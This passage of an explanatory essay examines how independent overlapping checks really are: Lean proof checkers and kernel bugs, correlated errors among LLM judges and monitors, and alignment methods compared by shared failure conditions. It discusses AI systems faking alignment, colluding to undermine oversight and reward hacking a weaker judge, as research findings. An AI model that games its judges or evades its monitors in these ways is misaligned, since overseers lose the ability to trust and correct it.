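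Confidence drops because an unsafe system that passes the first leg usually does so because the specification is bad, and it will pass the second leg for the same reason. A safe system is less likely to pass again, since a sound leg wrongly rejects 30% of safe systems. Two passes are therefore evidence of a bad specification. If each leg had its own specification, with the same 10% chance of error, two passes would raise confidence to about 98%.

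The accuracy of the legs and the difference between their methods are the same in both versions of the example, so the difference between 84% and 98% comes entirely from the shared specification. A second leg should therefore differ from the first in its assumptions as well as its method.

### Three questions about a machine-checked proof

AI systems now write mathematical proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Many are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to run the check, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the check succeed. Anthropic then gave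 him access to a computer with 96 processor cores.

A reader who wants to rely on such a proof needs to know three things. The first is whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which Lean's *kernel*, a small program that checks every step, can determine. The second is whether the kernel has a bug, which a separate checker may reveal. The third is whether the formal statement means what its authors announced, which somebody has to judge by reading it.

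In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack explained that a computer can settle whether a text is a valid proof under the rules of a formal system. But to believe the theorem, a person must also understand the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and Pollack thought no formal procedure could replace this understanding.

These checks have almost no overlap in the errors they can catch, which is close to the complete disjointness that Littlewood and colleagues dismissed. A person who reads only the statement cannot find a gap in the proof, and the kernel will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong theorem.

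### A second proof checker

Lean's developers have long recommended running important proofs through several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one would not be in another (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner says that very few serious bugs came to light for many years. AI models then became very good at finding them, and in 2026 there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and the other checkers.

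One of these bugs got past two checkers. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

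In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that the two checkers, Lean's kernel and nanoda, had unrelated bugs. The kernel skipped a check on certain definitions. Nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where the kernel would not check it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

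Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical of independent checkers. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compares storing huge proofs for outside checkers to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. De Moura replies in effect that checking with a second kernel still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

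The dates support de Moura, because nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a few days before Kumar published, so a current copy should have rejected the proof. Known kernel bugs were also so rare before 2026 that outside checkers had few chances to catch one, which makes Paulson's observation less damning than it sounds. But the incident shows that two checkers with independent bugs offer less protection when someone can search for a proof that exploits both bugs. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless a person explicitly asked it to.

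Lean's developers responded with forced diversity aimed at particular causes of failure. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in October they began distributing four additional checkers with Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out mistakes in the checking program itself, but the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions could still introduce an error.

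To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. In the anti-missile experiment, changing the language did little because the shared mistake was in the geometry. Here the proof covers the procedure, so most of the remaining risk is in the compiler, which changes with the language.

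Con-leche, one of the new checkers, still depends partly on the old one, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians who wanted to verify it turned to con-leche. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection, and they all guard against the same kind of fault.

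### Reading the formal statement

No number of proof checkers can show that a theorem is the intended one. The Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The kernel would give some protection here, because a false statement has no valid proof, but it doesn't protect against a true statement that is weaker than the one announced. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For one paper, which proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader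 who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that the code covered the whole result.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes the same problem on a small scale. The website applied the Xena Project's questions to 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved, so readers could be misled even though all six kernels were right. This is one small site auditing itself, so the proportion is weak evidence about other collections.

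Reading a statement can take a lot of work. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully.

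He thinks the best evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes sense for a theorem that a list is complete, because leaving out a group or defining one wrongly would probably make the theorem false, so the proof is a partial check on the statement. The reasoning would be much weaker for a theorem that some object exists, because an easier object might satisfy a badly written definition.

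In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise another question, whether the formal proof matches the one written for people to read. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match its written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace the flawed step. The formal theorem is still proved if its statement is right, but readers cannot assume that the written argument is sound.

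Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities in written mathematics, and that the task is harder than the problems at any fixed level of a standard scale of unsolvable problems. Their result concerns a general method for all texts, so a person or an AI model can still translate a particular statement correctly. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, relies on the kernel to check the proofs but warns that people still need to check that the statements match the papers.

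### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern description of the strong nuclear force, shows what a human reader can add. The proof establishes that a quantum version of the theory exists as a precise mathematical object. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. In early November, the committee was checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

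On 25 November the committee reported that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the proof passed them.

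More proof checkers would not have found this weakness, because the proof was correct. Someone had to know which properties make a theory a Yang–Mills theory and notice that the formal theorem did not guarantee enough of them. The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not given fair credit to earlier work, which is something else a proof checker cannot test.

The five members asked a different question, but they might still share blind spots, since they learned the theory from mostly the same literature. Their stronger tests reduce this risk somewhat. Other experts can examine the tests without reading the whole proof, and a computer can confirm that the proof meets any test written formally.

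Expert reading is also slow. After critics objected that the committee was withholding OpenAI's material during the review, the committee released the remaining material on 25 November, before it had finished its assessments. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about. Anyone with a large enough computer can now check the Lean proofs in that release, but nobody will have confirmed that the theorems mean what OpenAI says they mean until the experts finish reading.

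## How independent are AI models that check one another?

Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model check another. Models grade test answers, filter training data and monitor deployed models.

### Shared wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often models make the same mistake. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

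| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting. Often one wrong option is more plausible than the rest and would attract people as well as models, so any group of test-takers would probably exceed these figures somewhat.

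In a study by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and two on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the study controlled for whether models came from the same company. The same link between accuracy and shared mistakes appeared when 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés with job descriptions.

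Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. The corrected measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

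Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent and chose wrong options at random, they would agree on 52% of questions: 49% where both are right and 3% where both pick the same wrong option. If they agree on 76%, that is 24 percentage points above 52%, out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.5. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues calculated agreement from the probability that each model gave to every option, which also captures how confident the models were.

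One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the rise.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap in models' errors. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of apparent errors for good models than for weak ones. But these mistakes cannot explain all of the overlap, because Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between models on simple, curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

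Newer models still share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. The mean error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Correlations were only slightly higher for pairs from the same developer (0.53 and 0.40) than for pairs from different developers (0.46 and 0.38).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, but on different questions, so the comparison is loose. Surprising events also make almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reason differently.

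It is less clear whether the overlap still grows with accuracy. In the programming-contest study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

A developer who does not trust a single AI judge may ask several and take a majority vote. The number of *effective votes* in a panel of correlated judges is the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information. The formula for effective votes comes from survey statistics, where people who live near each other tend to give similar answers.

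Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of their average error adds up k variances and k(k−1) covariances of ρσ² each, and divides the total by k². That comes to σ²(1 + (k−1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

A panel of k judges counts as k independent votes when the correlation between judges, ρ, is 0, and as only one vote when ρ is 1. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

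Guneet Kohli of Apple applied the formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026. The nine judges came from seven model families and had a mean error correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Groups of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average, so adding the other four judges gained only about 0.22 votes.

The panel judged 1,000 items in each of four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they chose the better of two answers to a request. Kohli also simulated how well a majority vote would do if the same judges erred independently.

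| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three tasks and nearly tied with it on the fourth. But the best judge varied by task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and a developer without an answer key would not have known which to pick.

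Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. One standard method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, so judges who share errors get high estimates, and on MNLI it did worse than a simple majority. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 percentage points, even though Kohli used the answer key to set the weights. The best stable result on any task closed about 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A method that also accounted for the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but fell below a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

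Rewording the prompt made almost no difference either. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

The panel could fall short even if the judges did not influence one another. Kohli's simulation accounted for difficulty by grouping items according to how much people disagreed about them, and this explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI. But items that people find easy may still be hard for language models. Such differences in difficulty would make separate judges fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee described for programmers. For the first three tasks, the "right" answer was also the majority view of 100 people, so if the models shared an unusual but defensible reading, it would count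 as a shared error.

Kohli's judges, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement in September with 32 judges, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. When judging whether online comments were toxic, a panel of the same size was worth 1.68. The age of the models therefore does not explain Kohli's result, although both studies rely heavily on the same three sets of questions.

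### When every model is wrong

The effective-votes formula uses only the average correlation between pairs of judges, which does not determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose four kinds of fault are equally common and each of three judges misses two of them. In one arrangement, all three judges miss fault A, and each also misses a different one of B, C and D. In another, all three catch A, and a different pair of judges misses each of B, C and D. The correlation between every pair is zero in both arrangements, but the whole panel misses a quarter of the faults in the first and none in the second.

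In both arrangements, each judge misses half of the faults and each pair of judges shares exactly one missed fault, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet all three judges fail together on a quarter of the faults in the first arrangement and on none in the second. Chen proves that, in general, pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together.

The rate at which all models are wrong together limits what voting can achieve, because no method that picks one of their answers can be right on those questions. Chen asked 67 models from 21 providers the same competition mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 questions that every model answered. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key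 would noticeably change the measured rate.

On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions. A perfect method for choosing among the answers would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best model. Chen tried four automatic methods that chose a model for each question, but they did almost no better than using the best model for every question. It is hard to predict from a question's wording which model will be right when the strong ones disagree.

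### Panels that do help

Some panels of AI judges do outperform their best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The panel had 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each. The majority vote matched the reference labels for 95.0% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

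The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes. Kohli's panels had almost as many effective votes but mostly did worse than their best member, so the number of effective votes isn't enough to predict whether a panel will do better than its best member.

The comparison also favours the panel. For 89% of products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label because the panel agreed with the program that had generated the data. An expert reviewed 400 of these labels and would have overturned 12, which suggests that about 2% of all the reference labels are wrong in the panel's favour. Correcting them would lower the panel's score by about two points, and the best judge could then score higher than the panel if it had judged most of those products correctly. A second expert would have overturned only five of the 400, in which case the panel would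 still score higher.

The panel showed fairly clearly that using different models helps more than using different prompts. Judges that used the same model had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges that used different models. Three models with one prompt each scored 91.8% on average, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

Choosing a panel's members well can help more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues compared all possible panels of five or seven models drawn from their 32 judges, on four tasks. In all eight combinations of panel size and task, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate individual models, which developers might naturally choose. The researchers measured diversity as the number of independent human labellers who would give equally varied answers.

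Li and colleagues looked for the most diverse panel that was still more accurate than the original, and they had to replace only one or two judges to get it. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strong judges had been duplicating one another, so the panel lost little when one was removed.

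These gains are probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues chose the panels and scored them on the same items, and they compared thousands of candidates each time, so some would have done well by luck. With 1,000 items, a gain of 0.1 points is one extra correct answer. When they chose panels for accuracy alone, the gains were 0.7 to 2.7 points, which are harder to explain by luck but still need testing on new items.

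### Do different model families fail differently?

People often recommend having a model from one family check a model from another. Gorbett and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 15 models from five families. They gave the models the same true and false claims from five datasets, had each model judge them separately, and compared the results for every pair.

Each model's verdict was measured in two ways. The first was its output, the probability it gave to answering "yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The second was a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text. Two kinds of probe were trained. A mass-mean probe compares the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a statistical boundary between them.

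Using the probes, they compared pairs within and across families. Joint failure here means that both accept a false claim.

| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing model families reduced the correlation with both probes, but the joint failure rate fell by less than a percentage point with one and rose slightly with the other. Correlation accounted for about half of the joint failures, and the rest would be expected by chance at these error rates.

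Part of the rise with the logistic probe came from two families with only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, the logistic probes gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and the mass-mean probes still gave 9.8% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by looking at who made the models.

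This result depends on how accurate the models are. If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 4% of faults by chance and another 4.8% because of shared weaknesses. If each misses 2%, those figures fall to 0.04% and about 0.59%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a sixth of joint failures in the first case and about a quarter in the second. Mixing model families could therefore matter more for very accurate checkers than it did here, if it lowered their correlation by as much.

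### Reading activations instead of answers

A model's activations might contain signs of errors that are not visible in its answers, so probes that read two models' activations might share fewer errors than the models' outputs do. Because the models answered "yes" too readily, both accepted a false claim 30.2% of the time. For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that outputs and probes accepted the same number of claims. The joint failure rate was then 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for mass-mean probes.

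Almost all of this improvement came from the probes making fewer errors, which reduced the part of joint failure expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for outputs and 0.28 for probes. With logistic probes, errors were clearly more correlated than with outputs, but joint failure still fell.

The probes also had an advantage because Gorbett and colleagues trained them on claims with known answers but used the models' outputs without adjustment. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, so the comparison does not show how well they would judge claims after reasoning.

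### A test for shared errors that needs no answer key

Most measurements of joint failure need an answer key, which developers rarely have for a model's everyday work. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that finds some shared errors without an answer key by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

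In one worked example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. Suppose both models judge the other 90 pairs correctly.

| What both models accept | Pairs | Shared error? | Does the test find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the false claim | 4 | Yes | No |
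| Only the true claim | 90 | No | – |

The true rate of joint failure is 10%, and the test proves that it is at least 6%. The test cannot detect the other four errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call these errors *flips*. Flips are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as pairs that both models got right. The test also misses a shared error when one model accepts both claims and the other makes a flip.

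The test cannot set a useful upper limit either. In this example, the models accept a common claim in every pair. Judging from the answers alone, the other 94 pairs might all be flips, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

On real data, after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the outputs' bias toward "yes", the test caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. Of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted, 8% to 37% were false across three of the datasets, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false.

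A model that gives consistent answers rarely accepts both a claim and its opposite. When two such models share an error, it is nearly always a flip, in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one. The test therefore works least well on consistent models, which are the ones developers would most like to use. A result near zero may mean that the models share few errors, or only that they are consistent.

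Each pair must also contain exactly one true claim. "The heater costs £48 or less" and "The heater costs £48 or more" are both true if it costs exactly £48. Two models that accepted both would be right, but the test would record a shared error.

The models' confidence can still help reveal the flips. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both mass-mean probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. Of the least certain 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both accepted. A team that can review only some of the agreed claims could start with the least certain ones. Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors specifically to find shared errors, but these worked much less well on new datasets.

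### When a model checks another model's work

Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model had written. They warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, and several studies suggest that the choice of checker matters more in that setting.

A model that judges answers without an answer key has to rely on its own answers. Kim and colleagues found that this makes it overrate weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

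Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models and found that each judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The link between similarity and scores remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy.

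The problem is most obvious when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The checkers did not know which model had written an answer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine test sets and tested how well models judged the solutions. For each pairing of solver and checker, they calculated how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than all solutions. Models gained least from checking their own work, more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

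One reason may be that strong models already check themselves. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, so a second check by the same model may only repeat the first. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading models.

A model can still be useful for checking its own work if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the gains from such checks to several differences between writing and checking. The checker can compare several attempts and examine where they disagree. It can also concentrate on one claim, look up a source or do a calculation that the original attempts left out. Similarly, a proofreader who missed the wrong price for a heater in a shop's price list might find it if someone gave her last year's list and pointed to the heater.

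### When a less accurate checker is the better choice

A less accurate second checker can lead to fewer joint failures than a more accurate one if its errors overlap less with the first checker's. The best second checker is the one that misses the smallest share of the faults the first one missed.

Suppose the first model misses 10% of faults and a developer is considering three others:

| Second checker | Misses among all faults | Correlation with the first | Misses among faults the first missed | Joint failure |
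|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 10% | 0.36 | 42% | 4.2% |
| Different, weaker model | 20% | 0.10 | 32% | 3.2% |
| Different, much weaker model | 35% | 0.10 | 49% | 4.9% |

The dissimilar model misses 20% of faults, twice as many as the similar one, but it cuts joint failure by about a quarter. At a correlation of 0.10, it would lose this advantage if it missed more than about 29% of faults.

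A developer can directly measure how well each candidate checker catches faults that the first model missed, by collecting known examples and testing each candidate on them. This takes many known faults. In this example, the first model would miss only about a hundred out of a thousand, which is barely enough to tell a rate of 42% from one of 32%.

False alarms limit how weak the second checker can be. If either check can stop an item, a coin toss, which is independent of any model, would catch half of the faults that the first check missed, but it would also stop half of the sound items. A weaker model may have a milder form of this problem, since Kim and colleagues found that judges reject correct answers from models more accurate than themselves.

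A different checker must also be able to recognise the faults. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models find errors in difficult mathematics, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the answers of stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with errors made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-5 found its own errors more reliably than those of a model from another company. A weaker model from a third family would probably miss such errors too, and the developer would do better to give a strong checker new evidence.

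## Do AI alignment methods fail under the same conditions?

Developers also use *alignment methods*, which are meant to make a model behave well rather than catch its mistakes afterwards. No single method is reliable enough, so companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described combining protections, which they call defence in depth. Combining methods helps less if they fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven methods across seven possible failure conditions to see how much their weaknesses overlap.

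### Seven methods and seven conditions

Three of the methods train a model on feedback. In training on human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. Training on AI feedback replaces some or all of these people with a model that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

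In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Iterated amplification also relies on a person, who splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can handle. Their combined work trains a stronger system, and the process repeats.

In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with estimates of its uncertainty, but does not pursue goals.

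Dung and Mai ask whether each method might fail under these conditions:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", which is often a loss of performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight.
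- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.
- Judging: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table gives their verdicts from the paper's 2026 conference version. A cross means the method may fail under that condition, a dash means it should not, and a question mark means the answer is unclear.

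| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
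| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

The paper's text does not always match its table. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has a dash for both. They call extreme capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark for it. Their discussion names deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, although the table and their detailed analysis also include generalisation.

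The mismatch between the table and the text matters most for iterated amplification, which Dung and Mai consider promising because it has so few failure modes. It has two according to the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four according to the text.

### Why the three feedback methods share their weaknesses

Training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table. Training on human feedback differs from them only on collusion, because its ratings come from many people rather than another AI system. Leaving cost aside, all three methods may fail under the other five conditions.

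The three methods can fail together partly because they all rely on the same training pipeline. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then show it examples of good answers, and finally train it on feedback. The model has most of its abilities before the feedback begins, so if it has already learned to deceive, it can behave well during feedback training to avoid being changed. Emergent misalignment also seems to involve "evil" personas that models pick up from the original text, and none of the three methods reliably removes them.

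The other reason is that all three need a supervisor who can tell good work from bad. People cannot reliably reward true statements unless they know which statements are true. Replacing the person with a model provides a second opinion, but the model must make the same judgment, and one from the previous generation may also have difficulty judging the work of a much more capable successor.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept these drawbacks because they fear falling behind, and suggest that well-funded public projects might.

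### Why debate and representation engineering look complementary

Debate and representation engineering have almost opposite weaknesses in the table. Debate depends on a judge, so it may fail when the arguments become too advanced for people to follow. Dung and Mai compare this to gorillas judging a debate between humans. Representation engineering looks for the internal patterns behind a behaviour, so nobody has to understand the model's arguments. It also doesn't use a second AI system that could collude with the first.

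Representation engineering has trouble with deception because researchers apply it to an already capable model, which may be able to mislead them. Debate might expose such a model, since honest strategies can provably win under idealised conditions. Together, the two methods cover every condition except generalisation and possibly cost. Debate assumes that a model trained to be honest will stay honest in new situations, and representation engineering might teach a model to hide its deception better.

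Cost differs from the other conditions because a developer who uses two methods has to pay for both, so one method cannot make up for the expense of the other.

The conditions under which different methods fail may also occur together. Debate can expose a deceptive model only if the opposing debater tries to. If both debaters are copies of the same deceptive model, they may have a reason to cooperate. Deception could then defeat representation engineering directly and debate through collusion, even though the table does not list deception as a weakness they share.

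### What the table leaves out

Dung and Mai based the entries on their own judgement, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. They leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which they expect to be useful parts of defence in depth. Overlap between these seven methods therefore does not show that all of a developer's protections overlap.

A cross means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two crosses in a column do not show how often both methods fail together. Suppose capability jumps suddenly in 20% of cases, and each of two methods fails in half of those cases and in no others. Each method then fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent once a jump has happened, both fail in 5% of all cases. Depending on how the failures overlap, that figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the table would look the same.

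### How some of the entries hold up in experiments

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback and debate by training a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems with a judge weaker than the model. With AI feedback, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether it was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The critic wrote an objection before the judge voted and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

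When the model was trained on AI feedback alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning what the judge would accept. Adding debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and held up as training continued. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

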